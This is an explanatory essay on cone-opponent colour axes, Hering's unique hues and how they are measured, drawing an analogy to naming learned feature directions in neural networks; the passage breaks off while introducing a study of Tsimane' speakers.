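# Cone-opponent axes, Hering's unique hues, and whether a learned neural direction is the concept people name for it

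## What cones, unique hues and feature directions are

Human colour vision starts with three kinds of light receptor at the back of the eye. Further along the visual pathway, nerve cells subtract the signal of one kind of receptor from the signal of another. Psychology textbooks have long called the two main subtractions "red–green" and "blue–yellow". The labels go back to Ewald Hering, a nineteenth-century German physiologist who held that red, green, blue and yellow are the elementary hues. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (Belsten, Frady and Olshausen, 2026) summarises evidence that these subtractions do not line up with Hering's pairs. Researchers who study artificial neural networks similarly find a pattern in a network's internal numbers and call it "sentiment", "honesty" or "the assistant". In both fields, researchers have to work out when a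 measured quantity deserves the name of a human concept.

### Three numbers for every colour

Cones are the receptors for daylight vision. L cones are most sensitive to long wavelengths of light, M cones to middle ones and S cones to short ones. The sensitivities of L and M cones peak at wavelengths close together, and most lights that excite one type also excite the other.

A cone's output is a single number that depends on the total light it receives, with each wavelength weighted by the cone's sensitivity to it. A receptor therefore responds equally to a light at the wavelength where it is most sensitive and to a light twice as strong at a wavelength where it is half as sensitive. *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* uses this example to explain the principle of univariance, and concludes that one receptor on its own is colour-blind.

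So the brain has to get colour by comparing cones. For any small patch of light, it has three numbers to work with, which are the strengths of the L, M and S cone responses. Two lights that give the same three numbers look the same, however different they are physically, and infinitely many lights can share one triplet, according to the textbook chapter *Color Vision*. A screen can therefore match the colour of a lemon by mixing its own red, green and blue lights to produce the same L, M and S responses, without reproducing the light that comes off the lemon.

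L, M and S cones do not correspond neatly to red, green and blue. *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to a direct test for M cones. No ordinary light excites M cones alone, because their sensitivity overlaps with that of the other two types. The team therefore mapped the cones in a small area of each subject's retina, tracked the eye's movements and aimed tiny doses of laser light at the M cones only. If M meant green, the subjects should have seen the purest green ever seen. They did see a colour more saturated than any natural light can produce, but their names for it included "teal", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue". This was not a pure M signal, because by the team's best estimate two-thirds of the light the cones caught went to neighbouring cones.

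There is also some evidence linking M cones to green. *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* reports that when experimenters stimulated cones one at a time, L cones often, but not always, produced a reddish sensation and M cones a greenish one.

### An axis is a weighted sum

To compare cones, pick three weights, one for each type, multiply each cone signal by its weight and add the results:

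response = w_L × L + w_M × M + w_S × S

An axis is a weighted sum of the three cone signals. With weights of 1, −1 and 0 for L, M and S, the sum is L − M, which is positive when the L signal is larger and negative when the M signal is larger. The axis's null is the set of colours for which the sum is zero. *Colour Constancy Across the Life Span* explains that the null forms a flat plane in the three-dimensional space of cone signals, and that the weights, drawn as an arrow, are at right angles to it. Changing the arrow's direction therefore tilts the plane.

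Here are four invented colours and two invented axes. Nobody fitted the weights to a real eye.

| Colour | L, M, S | L − M | L − 1.5M + S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 7, 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| B | 10, 8, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 8, 8, 2 | 0 | −2 |
| D | 6, 9, 3 | −3 | −4.5 |

For colour B the right-hand sum is 10 − 12 + 2 = 0. Both axes put the four colours in the same order, and the correlation between the two columns is above 0.99, but C is neutral on one axis and B on the other. Checking only that the response rises from D to A therefore can't distinguish the two axes.

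The axes that matter in early vision are the cone-opponent axes, which set L against M, and S against L and M together.

### Hering's hues are claims about appearance

Hering started instead from how colours look, relying largely on introspection. He set out his theory in *Zur Lehre vom Lichtsinne*, six papers from 1872 to 1875 that became a book in 1878. Most hues look like blends. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, and purple both reddish and bluish. But somewhere between orange and lime there is a yellow that looks neither reddish nor greenish. One particular red, one green and one blue also look unmixed, and these four colours are the unique hues.

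Hering also noticed that some blends never turn up. There are yellowish greens and bluish greens, but under normal conditions nobody sees a reddish green or a yellowish blue. Colour opponency is the name for this claim: red excludes green, and yellow excludes blue. (Hering had a third pair, black and white, which matters less here.)

Abramov, Gordon and colleagues (2012), in *Sex and vision II*, showed 105 people flashes of light of a single wavelength and asked what percentage of each hue was red, yellow, green or blue, in any combination. No one ever combined red with green, which is good evidence that the members of a pair exclude each other. The study is weaker evidence that four hues are enough to describe every hue, because the participants had no other hue words to choose from.

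*An Opponent-Process Theory of Color Vision* (Hurvich and Jameson, 1957) quantifies the connection between these two observations. It describes one response that is positive for reddish lights and negative for greenish ones, and another that is positive for yellowish lights and negative for bluish ones. Hurvich and Jameson measured both by hue cancellation, in which an observer adds one coloured light to another until a named tint disappears. The short-wavelength end of the spectrum looks violet, which is a reddish blue. As wavelength increases, the red–green response reaches zero at unique blue, where only blue is left. Blue-greens follow until the yellow–blue response reaches zero at unique green, and then yellow-greens until the red–green response reaches zero again at unique yellow. The spectrum ends in reds that still have some yellow in them.

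Yellow and blue are the best colours for testing a supposed red–green axis, because its response to unique yellow and unique blue should be zero.

In *On the Nature of Unique Hues*, Mollon and Jordan (1997) follow the physiologist Giles Brindley in distinguishing reports that two lights look the same or different from descriptions of a sensation's quality, such as calling a light pure yellow. Reports of sameness are fairly safe to interpret, because two lights that send identical signals to the brain should look identical. Mollon and Jordan see no secure rule for inferring what nerve cells do from descriptions of quality. The term "unique hue" therefore refers to what people pick out when asked for an unmixed colour, and does not imply that the brain contains a cell for each unique hue.

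### Directions in artificial networks

An artificial neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. While it processes a sentence or a picture, the state of each layer is a list of numbers, one per unit, often thousands in all. A direction assigns a fixed weight to every unit. Multiplying each unit's number by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, the projection of the layer's state onto that direction. The calculation is the same as for L − M, but with thousands of numbers instead of three.

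A single state projects onto every direction at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a mountain image, for which a layer's activity might lie far along directions for "peak", "tallness", "symmetry" and perhaps even "Matterhorn". The idea that networks encode features this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They list directions for the sentiment of film reviews, honesty, political leaning and the latitude of places, and exceptions such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

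*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes directions for 1,036 concepts, each paired with an antagonist, so every direction has two named ends, much like Hering's pairs.

Researchers find and name directions in several ways, including simple classifiers called probes, auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders, and sometimes plain subtraction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had language models play up to 275 characters and recorded the average internal activity for each. They subtracted the average over the characters from the model's average activity when it answered as its usual self, and named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. They also used a statistical procedure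 to find the main lines along which the characters differ, and named those lines by looking at which characters fell at either end. Some of these names include a question mark, as in "Passionate ↔ Robotic?".

Even a name without a question mark may cover more than one thing. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the recipe in 31 languages, mainly on the model Qwen3-32B. They compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In that model, two English runs scored 0.969 against each other. The Spanish axis scored 0.911 against the English one, and the Swahili axis only 0.378. Noise explains at most part of that gap, since two Swahili runs scored 0.886 against each other. Random directions in such a large space would score close to 0, so the Swahili and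 English axes have something in common, but they are far from identical.

### Three claims in one name

"This is the red–green axis" sounds like one statement. It contains at least three, about response, position and use.

The claim about response is that the axis gives high values when people say red and low values when people say green. This claim is the easiest to check and to satisfy. In the table above, if people called A and B reddish and D greenish, either axis would do fairly well. Networks have the same problem. *From Stories to Features* warns that a large projection may come from a nearby or correlated direction. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier case in which the choice of labels mattered. Researchers had trained a network on records of the board game Othello, then trained probes to read from its internal activity which squares held black discs and which held white. The probes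 were 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. If they had tried only black and white, they would have had partial success and a misleading name for what the probes were reading.

Position is more demanding, because the null of the axis has to fall where people see neither red nor green, and its extremes where they see the most of either. L − M doesn't meet this requirement. By Mollon and Jordan's figures, unique blue lies at about 475 nanometres, close to the 460 nanometres at which the M signal is largest relative to the L signal. Unique blue looks neither red nor green, yet it moves L − M almost as far towards the supposed green end as any single wavelength can.

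Unique yellow also lies off the cone-opponent axes. If the two axes form a cross with L − M running horizontally, a yellow without red or green should lie on the vertical axis, at 270 degrees. *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina* places it at about 310 degrees. The size of the error depends on how one scales the two axes. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming*, which uses its own scaling and a single straight border between reddish and greenish colours, finds an error of only about 9.6 degrees. Such a small error helps explain why the name "red–green" could seem right for so long.

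We can also ask whether a flat, factual sentence lands at zero on a direction called "sentiment", and whether the most glowing reviews land at the positive end. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss a single unit that tracked the sentiment of film reviews reasonably well and became known as the "sentiment neuron". They would prefer a new word for it, because they expect it to differ from human sentiment in systematic ways, and using the familiar word makes people less likely to look for those differences.

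The third claim is that the rest of the system uses the number as red versus green, so that changing the number alone would change what the person sees or says about red and green. A correct null can't establish this. An experimenter can collect all the lights that someone calls neither reddish nor greenish and solve for the weights that give zero for them. The null will then match that person's judgements as closely as any flat plane can, whether or not any cell in the brain computes the sum. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) makes a similar point about networks, that being able to label a feature does not show what the feature does in the computation. *VASAE* (2026) proposes a way of naming features automatically, but treats the name as a handle and a starting point for inspection, and cautions that a named feature can make an interpretation look more complete than it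 is.

So the claim about response can be true while the claims about position and use are both false.

Researchers can test how a direction is used more easily in a network than in a brain, because they can add the direction to the network's activity and see how the output changes. This is called steering. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the assistant end of their axis, the models became more likely to take on other identities, as the axis's name suggests. When steered further, they often adopted a mystical, theatrical style of speech, which would be hard to predict from the name.

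## How cone signals are combined into two opponent axes

Between the cones and the visual cortex, a colour signal passes through a handful of steps. The eye does most of the arithmetic itself.

### From cone catches to contrasts

As a formula, the weighted total of light that an L cone receives is:

L = sum over wavelengths of (power × L-cone sensitivity)

M and S are calculated the same way. For a light of 605 nanometres, which looks orange, the textbook chapter *Color Vision* gives L = 0.775, M = 0.265 and S = 0, on a scale where each cone type has a peak sensitivity of 1. These totals, or cone catches, measure how much light the cones absorb. A cone's electrical signal is not proportional to its catch, so formulas that subtract catches are approximations.

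The visual system then compares each catch with the surroundings and responds mostly to the change from the background. Black ink in sunlight still looks black, even though it can send more light to the eye than white paper does indoors. If the background gives an L catch of L_b and a patch changes it by ΔL, the L contrast is ΔL / L_b. A change from 100 to 110 is a contrast of 10 per cent, as is a change from 1,000 to 1,100.

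### Subtraction in the retina, relay in the LGN

Retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, compare signals from different cone types by adding some and subtracting others. These signals reach them through bipolar cells. Each ganglion cell collects signals from a small area of the retina, its receptive field, where some cones raise its firing rate and others lower it. Because the cell also fires at rest, it can represent a negative total by firing below its resting rate.

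Midget ganglion cells take L-cone and M-cone signals and subtract one from the other. In some, one cone type feeds the centre of the receptive field and the other feeds a surrounding ring, while in others both inputs cover the same area. S cones excite small bistratified ganglion cells through one class of bipolar cell, and L and M cones inhibit them through another. Parasol ganglion cells add L-cone and M-cone signals, with little or no S-cone input.

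The fibres run to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a structure deep in the brain that passes signals on to the cortex. Midget cells connect to its parvocellular layers, parasol cells to its magnocellular layers and small bistratified cells to its koniocellular layers. LGN cells have nearly the same receptive fields as the ganglion cells that feed them, so an electrode in the LGN records the result of a subtraction the retina has already done.

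Even at this stage, each cell type doesn't correspond exactly to one axis. Parasol cells pool light over areas too large to account for how sharply people see light and dark edges. Midget cells don't always subtract, because the surround's signal arrives slightly later than the centre's. With fast flicker, this delay can bring the two signals into step, so that an L−M cell responds much as an L+M cell would.

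The two subtractions also differ in age. Michael Webster, in the handbook chapter *Color Vision*, dates the comparison of S cones with a longer-wavelength receptor to roughly 500 million years ago. Separate L and M cones appeared only about 40 million years ago, and the genes for their pigments are still 98 per cent alike.

### One patch, worked through

*Color Vision*, the textbook chapter, writes the three signals in general form as dL − eM, aS − (bL + cM) and fL + gM, where the letters a to g stand for positive weights that researchers fit to data. One common way to set the weights uses contrasts:

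luminance = (ΔL + ΔM) / (L_b + M_b)

L−M = ΔL / L_b − ΔM / M_b

S−(L+M) = ΔS / S_b − (ΔL + ΔM) / (L_b + M_b)

Luminance here means light intensity weighted by the eye's sensitivity. A patch that differs from the background only in being lighter or darker changes all three cone catches by the same percentage. With these weights, such a patch correctly gives zero on both difference axes.

An invented pinkish-purple patch on a white background serves as an example. The proportions for white come from *Variations in normal color vision. I. Cone-opponent axes* (Webster, Miyahara and colleagues, 2000).

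| | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 656.8 | 343.2 | 18.25 |
| Patch | 666.8 | 333.2 | 23.25 |
| Change | +10 | −10 | +5 |
| Contrast | +1.5% | −2.9% | +27.4% |

The luminance signal is (10 − 10) / 1,000 = 0, so the patch is as luminous as the background. The L−M signal is 1.5 + 2.9 = 4.4 per cent. The S−(L+M) signal is 27.4 per cent, because there is no luminance change to subtract.

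Increasing the light from the patch by a tenth raises luminance to 10 per cent, L−M to 4.9 per cent and S−(L+M) to 30.1 per cent. Both difference signals grow by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

### Two maps of the same colours

It is often useful to remove brightness, which the MacLeod–Boynton diagram, published by Donald MacLeod and Robert Boynton in 1979, does by dividing by luminance. Its horizontal coordinate is L / (L + M) and its vertical coordinate is S / (L + M). The patch is at (0.6668, 0.02325) whether or not we brighten it, and the white background is at (0.6568, 0.01825). Moving horizontally exchanges L for M without changing S, while moving vertically changes only S.

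The Derrington–Krauskopf–Lennie (DKL) space has the background colour at the centre of a similar plane, called the cone-opponent plane, and a luminance axis running through it at right angles. Distance from the centre gives the strength of a colour, and the angle gives its hue. *Higher Order Color Mechanisms* (Krauskopf, Williams and colleagues, 1986) uses a version in which colours at 0 degrees look reddish, those at 90 greenish yellow, those at 180 greenish and those at 270 purplish. Webster and colleagues flip the plane's vertical axis, so purple is at 90.

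Treating hue as an angle requires choosing how long to draw one unit of S−(L+M) relative to one unit of L−M in the plane, and the cone catches don't determine that choice.

The pinkish-purple patch has a hue angle of 81 degrees when plotted using its raw contrasts, 4.4 across and 27.4 up. Webster and colleagues instead made one unit on each axis equal to the smallest change from white that people could detect, averaged over four observers. Their scaling multiplies the patch's distance from white by 2,754 horizontally and 4,099 vertically. The patch is then 0.01 × 2,754 = 27.5 across and 0.005 × 4,099 = 20.5 up, at an angle of 37 degrees.

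In earlier work, Webster and colleagues had chosen units that equalised the effects of adapting to strong colours. Compared with those units, the newer ones make L−M values 1.4 times as large and divide S−(L+M) values by 1.35. In the older units, the same light from the patch has an angle of 55 degrees.

Changing the relative scale of the two axes changes the angle of every hue except those at the four ends of the axes. Unique yellow therefore lies off both axes on any scale, but how many degrees off depends on the scale.

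The axes also differ from person to person, although most laboratories calculate them for a standard observer. Webster and colleagues measured them in six people, using coloured backgrounds that reduced the sensitivity of either the S cones or the L and M cones. The L−M axes averaged −2.6 degrees, close to the standard 0. The S−(L+M) axes averaged 99.6 degrees, compared with the standard 90, and ranged from 91.8 to 102.7. Variation in the yellow pigment over the centre of the retina is one major reason for these differences. The team checked one observer's S−(L+M) axis with a separate hue-matching task, which gave 100.3 degrees, close to the measured 99.5.

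### Adapting to one axis at a time

Any two lines through the centre of the plane could serve as its axes. The case that the visual system uses these two in particular depends heavily on an experiment by John Krauskopf, David Williams and David Heeley (1982).

The experimenters used habituation, the loss of sensitivity that follows strong stimulation. Observers watched a field whose colour swung back and forth along one line through white at constant luminance. After about 30 seconds, the experimenters measured thresholds, the smallest brief colour changes that observers could notice, in many directions within the plane of constant luminance.

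Suppose one mechanism computes L−M and another computes S−(L+M). A field that varies along the L−M axis drives only the first mechanism, because S−(L+M) stays constant. Thresholds should therefore rise for tests along L−M but not for tests along S−(L+M). A field that varies along a diagonal drives both mechanisms, so thresholds should rise for tests in all directions.

The results fitted this prediction. When the field varied only the L and M signals, thresholds rose for every test colour except those that varied only S. When the field varied only S, thresholds rose for every test colour except those that varied only L and M. When the field varied along any other direction, thresholds rose for all test colours, so this selective pattern does not hold for just any pair of perpendicular lines. Krauskopf, Williams and Heeley called the lines that showed it cardinal directions.

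In a later variant, Krauskopf and colleagues changed the background for one second and tested each observer 200 milliseconds afterwards. After a step towards greenish yellow, the threshold for detecting a purplish test, in the opposite direction along the same axis, was about six times higher for one observer and four times higher for the other. Thresholds for reddish and greenish tests barely changed.

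In the same 1986 paper, Krauskopf and colleagues concluded that later stages of the visual system contain further mechanisms, tuned to many intermediate directions. If there are only two mechanisms, then as the habituating direction rotates, the largest rise in threshold should stay on one cardinal axis, vanish at some intermediate angle where all thresholds rise equally, and then jump to the other axis. When they reanalysed the 1982 data, they found that the peak instead followed the habituating direction around the circle, even between the axes, where the effect was weak.

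The number of colour mechanisms remains unsettled. Eskew (2009) reviewed the evidence and found that researchers had interpreted most of it as favouring mechanisms beyond the two cardinal ones. But experiments that hide a colour in visual noise gave inconsistent results, and experiments on telling faint colours apart suggested a very limited number of mechanisms near threshold. The cardinal axes are therefore best understood as describing an early stage of processing, and the brain may well recombine their signals later.

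### Recording from single cells

Thresholds measure what a whole observer can detect, but they don't identify the cells responsible. *Chromatic mechanisms in lateral geniculate nucleus of macaque* (1984) reports Andrew Derrington, John Krauskopf and Peter Lennie's search for those cells, using electrodes in the macaque LGN.

Their method uses the null of a weighted sum. If a cell adds and subtracts cone signals in fixed proportions, an experimenter can swap certain lights for one another without the cell responding. Finding those lights reveals the cell's weights.

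Each cell responded best when the light varied in one particular direction, and not at all when it varied at right angles to that. In between, the response generally followed the cosine of the angle between the light's direction and the cell's preferred one:

response = gain × contrast × cos(angle between them)

A cell responds fully to a colour in its preferred direction, half as much to one 60 degrees away, and not at all to one 90 degrees away. A weighted sum of the colour's two coordinates predicts this pattern. A colour of strength c at angle θ has coordinates c cos θ and c sin θ, and any weighted sum of these is a single cosine in θ that peaks in the direction of the weights.

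Among the parvocellular neurons, two classes emerged. For changes at constant luminance, one responded best near the L−M axis and the other near the S−(L+M) axis. (Later anatomical work traced the S-cone signals to small bistratified cells, and textbooks now generally assign them to the koniocellular layers.)

Human thresholds and recordings from monkey neurons give roughly the same two axes. The agreement is impressive because the methods have so little in common, but it is only approximate. The parvocellular cells varied a good deal in how they weighted the cones, and the two axes are the centres of two loose clusters.

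### What removing correlations gives

The eye computes these two differences rather than others largely because L and M cones have overlapping sensitivities and so produce nearly the same signal.

Suppose, as a simplified example with invented figures, that the L and M signals across a scene each have a variance of 1 and that their correlation is 0.98. The variance of L + M is then 1 + 1 + 1.96 = 3.96, and the variance of L − M is 1 + 1 − 1.96 = 0.04. The standard deviation of the sum is therefore about ten times that of the difference. The sum and the difference are also uncorrelated, because their covariance is the variance of L minus the variance of M, which is zero.

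A nerve fibre has a limited range of firing rates. If it carried the L-cone signal alone, it would use nearly all of that range for changes that also appear in the M-cone signal. Carrying L − M instead allows the fibre to amplify the difference about tenfold and use its whole range for it.

Principal component analysis extends the idea to three signals. It finds the weighted sum with the largest variance, then the one with the largest remaining variance among those at right angles to the first, and then the last one left. The resulting signals are all uncorrelated. Add an S signal to the example, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.90 with both L and M:

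| | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| M | 0.98 | 1 | 0.90 |
| S | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |

The components, with their weights in the order L, M, S, are:

| Component | Weights | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1, 0.97) | 95.1% |
| Second | (−1, −1, 2.06) | 4.2% |
| Third | (1, −1, 0) | 0.7% |

The third component, (1, −1, 0), can be checked by hand. A set of weights is a principal component if multiplying it by the table of covariances only rescales it. Here the first row gives 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, the second gives 0.98 − 1 = −0.02 and the third gives 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, so the result is the original weights times 0.02. S has zero weight because it is equally correlated with L and M, which makes its covariance with L − M zero. As the three correlations approach one another, the first two components approach (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 2).

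Gershon Buchsbaum and Allan Gottschalk (1983) showed that principal component analysis turns three overlapping cone signals into one light–dark signal and two opponent ones. Daniel Ruderman and colleagues (1998) applied it to the logarithms of cone responses to natural scenes and found weights for L, M and S close to (1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, 0). Apart from scale, the last two are S−(L+M) and L−M. The first matches luminance less closely, because it weights all three cones equally, while the usual luminance formula leaves S out.

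The calculation uses only the light from the scenes and the sensitivities of the cones, not colour names, so the weights would be the same for a species with our cones and no words for colour. It gives a reason for an eye to compute L−M, but doesn't justify calling the result "red–green".

Removing correlations does not determine a unique set of axes. In the example above, L and M − 0.98L are also uncorrelated, as are many other pairs. Principal component analysis narrows the choice by requiring the weights to lie at right angles. This condition depends on the units used for each cone signal, so doubling all the S values changes the components. Other criteria give other directions from the same kind of data, as Belsten, Frady and Olshausen found when they looked for a code in which few units are active at a time.

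## How the unique hues are measured, and what the measurements show

Researchers can find a unique hue only by asking people what a colour looks like, whereas they found the cone-opponent axes without asking anyone to name a colour. An observer can pick out an unmixed hue, estimate how much red, yellow, green and blue a colour contains, or use one hue to cancel another.

### Setting a unique hue

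The most direct method is to show people a range of colours and ask them to pick the pure one. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen (2014), in *No difference in variability of unique hue selections and binary hue selections*, showed 50 people a ring of 25 coloured segments of equal luminance and asked them to choose, for example, "a red that is neither too orange nor too purple". After the first choice, a new ring showed a quarter of the hue circle in 25 segments, so people could choose more finely. The program shifted this range at random to stop people from just tapping the middle. Each person chose each hue 20 times over two sessions.

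Unique yellow can also be set by mixing red and green light until the mixture looks neither reddish nor greenish, though it may not look yellow either. In *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina*, the lights were so small that only a few cones sampled them, and the mixture might have looked white, so the researchers also had some subjects rate the hues of the mixtures.

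People with normal colour vision disagree considerably about which wavelengths look like the unique hues. *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation* gives ranges of 458 to 495 nanometres for unique blue, 490 to 555 for unique green and 544 to 594 for unique yellow. These ranges overlap, so a light that one person calls pure green can be another person's pure blue. Most people differ by less than the full range. In one group of 50, 38 placed unique green between 500 and 507 nanometres.

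Measurements of the unique hues also depend on the method. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen compared average settings from several studies and found that unique yellow ranged from 571 to 578 nanometres and unique green from 498 to 549. Most of these studies tested about 50 people or more, so chance differences between samples explain only a small part of the spread. For most people, no single wavelength looks purely red.

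### Hue scaling

In hue scaling, the observer rates the share of each unique hue in a colour. Matera, Emery and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of two methods of hue scaling*, showed 28 people 36 colours from around the cone-opponent plane, about 10 degrees apart. Observers entered percentages of red, yellow, green and blue in steps of 5, which had to add up to 100. The percentages convert to an angle:

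perceived angle = arctan [(blue − yellow) / (red − green)]

Red is at 0 degrees, blue at 90, green at 180 and yellow at 270, so a colour rated 50 per cent blue and 50 per cent green has a perceived angle of 135 degrees. Plotting the perceived angle against the colour's angle in the cone-opponent plane gives a person's hue-scaling function.

The program rejected any answer that combined red with green or blue with yellow, so the results can't show whether the colors in each pair exclude each other. The study by Abramov and colleagues is better evidence because its participants were free to combine red with green and never did.

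Percentage ratings are also problematic because an untrained observer may not find it obvious that purple consists of red and blue, and nobody knows whether a person who answers "60 per cent red" sees that much redness. Matera and colleagues therefore gave the same people a second task, in which they turned a needle on a compass with the four hues at its main points. For a purple, they pointed the needle between red and blue, closer to the one it resembled more.

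On average the two tasks gave similar results, but people exaggerated the dominant hue more when they used percentages. This bias was 0.18 for percentages and 0.09 for the compass, on a scale from 0, where ratings change smoothly from one hue to the next, to 1, where they jump at the boundary. Both values are small, but the difference shows that the way people answer affects the shape of the curve.

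### Hue cancellation

Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich introduced their version of hue cancellation in 1955. If the test light is a yellowish green, the observer adds blue light of a fixed wavelength until the mixture looks neither yellow nor blue. The mixture still looks green, but at this stage the observer judges only yellow and blue. The amount of blue light needed measures how yellow the test light was. If another test light needs twice as much, its yellow response is twice as large.

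The procedure continues through all the wavelengths that look yellowish. A fixed yellow light then cancels the bluish wavelengths, a fixed green cancels the reddish ones and a fixed red cancels the greenish ones. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments*, list the cancelling lights for the two observers, J and H, who share their initials with the two authors:

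| Cancelling light | Observer J | Observer H |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 467 nm | 475 nm |
| Green | 490 nm | 500 nm |
| Yellow | 588 nm | 580 nm |
| Red | 700 nm | 700 nm |

A cancelling light doesn't have to be a unique hue. Light of 700 nanometres looks slightly yellowish, so using it to remove green also adds some yellow. The added yellow doesn't affect the measurement as long as the observer judges only red and green at that stage.

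Hurvich and Jameson plotted the results as the red–green and yellow–blue curves whose zeros mark unique blue, green and yellow. From these curves they calculated a "hue coefficient", which is one chromatic response divided by the total of the chromatic responses. If a wavelength had a yellow response of 0.3 and a green response of 0.2 (invented figures), its yellow coefficient would be 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 per cent. In hue scaling, people estimate this percentage directly.

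The theory also predicts how hues change with brightness. Hurvich and Jameson assumed that the yellow–blue response grows faster than the red–green one, by about 20 per cent for each tenfold increase in luminance. After one such increase, an orange that is half red and half yellow would become about 55 per cent yellow. A unique yellow should keep its hue because it produces no red–green response. Unique hues would then have a special property that researchers could test without asking whether a colour looks pure. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen cite mixed evidence, with some studies finding relatively large shifts near unique green and others finding only small shifts for green, blue and yellow.

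### The case for four elementary hues

Werner and Bieber (1997) give the strongest reading of such results in *Hue opponency*. They hold that a full description of the hues we see needs all four of Hering's colour terms and no others, and they cite hue cancellation in particular as support.

Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022), in *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, reject Hering's theory but accept that people find hue cancellation easy and intuitive. They also note that people need remarkably similar amounts of green light to turn an orange into unique yellow. If people agree without effort or training, one could also take this as evidence that the four hues are built into the visual system.

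The task is harder when people must decide for themselves which hues are unique. In *Unique hues as revealed by unique-hue selecting versus partial hue-matching*, Logvinenko and Geithner asked 173 inexperienced observers to pick out the coloured papers that had a unique hue. Only 55 picked exactly four, and the others picked anything from none to nine. They attribute the variation to ambiguity about what makes a hue unique. In a cancellation experiment, the experimenter has already resolved that ambiguity by naming the hues, so agreement about where yellow stops looking reddish is weaker evidence that yellow is elementary than it first appears.

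### Cancellation by a network that changes nothing

Vila-Tomás and colleagues asked whether the cancellation curves reveal anything about how the brain combines cone signals. They ran a version of the experiment on what they call an identity network, whose output is the same as its input, so it never subtracts one cone signal from another.

For each wavelength, the researchers gave the network a test light and a grey reference. An optimisation program then adjusted the amounts of four cancelling lights, at observer H's wavelengths, until the network's response to the mixture was as close as possible to its response to grey. When the solution required a negative amount of a light, as it sometimes did, that light was added to the grey instead, as is usual in colour matching.

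The resulting curves closely resembled the human ones whether the input was L, M and S signals, the red, green and blue values of a digital image, or signals already in opponent form. We therefore can't infer from a human-like pair of opponent curves which of these codes a system uses.

The reason is that cancellation amounts to a change of basis, which means describing the same points with different axes. Leaving brightness aside, each light has two coordinates in the cone-opponent plane, with grey at (0, 0). Adding two lights adds their coordinates. Here are some invented positions:

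| Light | L−M | S−(L+M) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 1 |
| Green | −4 | −1 |
| Yellow | 2 | −3 |
| Blue | −2 | 3 |
| Purple test light | 2 | 4 |

Adding one unit of green and one of yellow turns the purple light grey, because 2 − 4 + 2 = 0 and 4 − 1 − 3 = 0. The purple therefore counts as one unit of red and one of blue. For a test light with coordinates x and y, solving the same two equations gives:

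red–green value = (3x + 2y) / 14

yellow–blue value = (x − 4y) / 14

The red–green value is zero for the yellow and blue lights, as it should be for a mechanism that signals red against green, even though there is no such mechanism here. The weights 3 and 2 come entirely from the positions of the cancelling lights.

If we keep the red and green lights but replace the yellow and blue ones with a purple at (0, 2) and a yellowish green at (0, −2), the red–green value becomes x / 4, which is L−M on a different scale. The yellow light's value goes from 0 to 0.5, so it now counts as partly red, even though the network hasn't changed.

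Vila-Tomás and colleagues do this calculation with three coordinates, using grey as the third direction. They put the coordinates of the new directions into the columns of a matrix, invert it and multiply the result by the coordinates of each wavelength. When they tried other sets of cancelling lights, the curves moved away from the human ones. The best matches were at or very near the classical choice.

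In the human task, a person stops when the patch looks neither yellow nor blue, even if it still looks green, whereas the network has to reach grey. Vila-Tomás and colleagues don't consider this difference fundamental, because a person could go on to cancel the remaining hue. But the difference affects where the zeros of the curves come from. A person's red–green curve crosses zero where that person sees neither red nor green. If colour signals add up in a simple way, using a different red light to cancel green changes the height of that part of the curve but doesn't move the crossing.

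The network's zeros have to come from the lights it is given, because it has no information about whether a light looks reddish. Observer H's blue, green and yellow lights were close to colours that people call unique. The experimenters therefore supplied the human judgement when they chose the lights, which explains why the classical choice worked best.

Hurvich and Jameson had described much of this relationship in 1957. They pointed out that opponent curves for other people could be calculated from ordinary colour-matching data, which depend on the cones, if one assumed where those people's unique hues lay. The cancellation experiment therefore adds little beyond the positions of the unique hues, which agrees with Mollon and Jordan's view that it only extends the basic method of finding them. It can also test whether colour signals simply add, and Vila-Tomás and colleagues cite several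 studies showing that they do so only approximately.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues consider recordings from cells the strongest evidence for opponent coding, and suggest that habituation experiments like those of Krauskopf and colleagues may reveal more about this coding than hue cancellation does. They don't claim that the unique hues are by-products of the cancelling lights, or that the brain lacks opponent cells.

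### Asking Tsimane' speakers for neither red nor green

If hue cancellation depends on the unique hues, it matters whether everyone picks out the same ones. Most people who take part in these experiments grew up with crayons and picture books that present red, yellow, green and blue as the basic colours. Conway and colleagues looked for people without this background among the Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon. The Tsimane' language has a word for red, *jaines*, and one for green, *shandyes*, but no consistent word for yellow.

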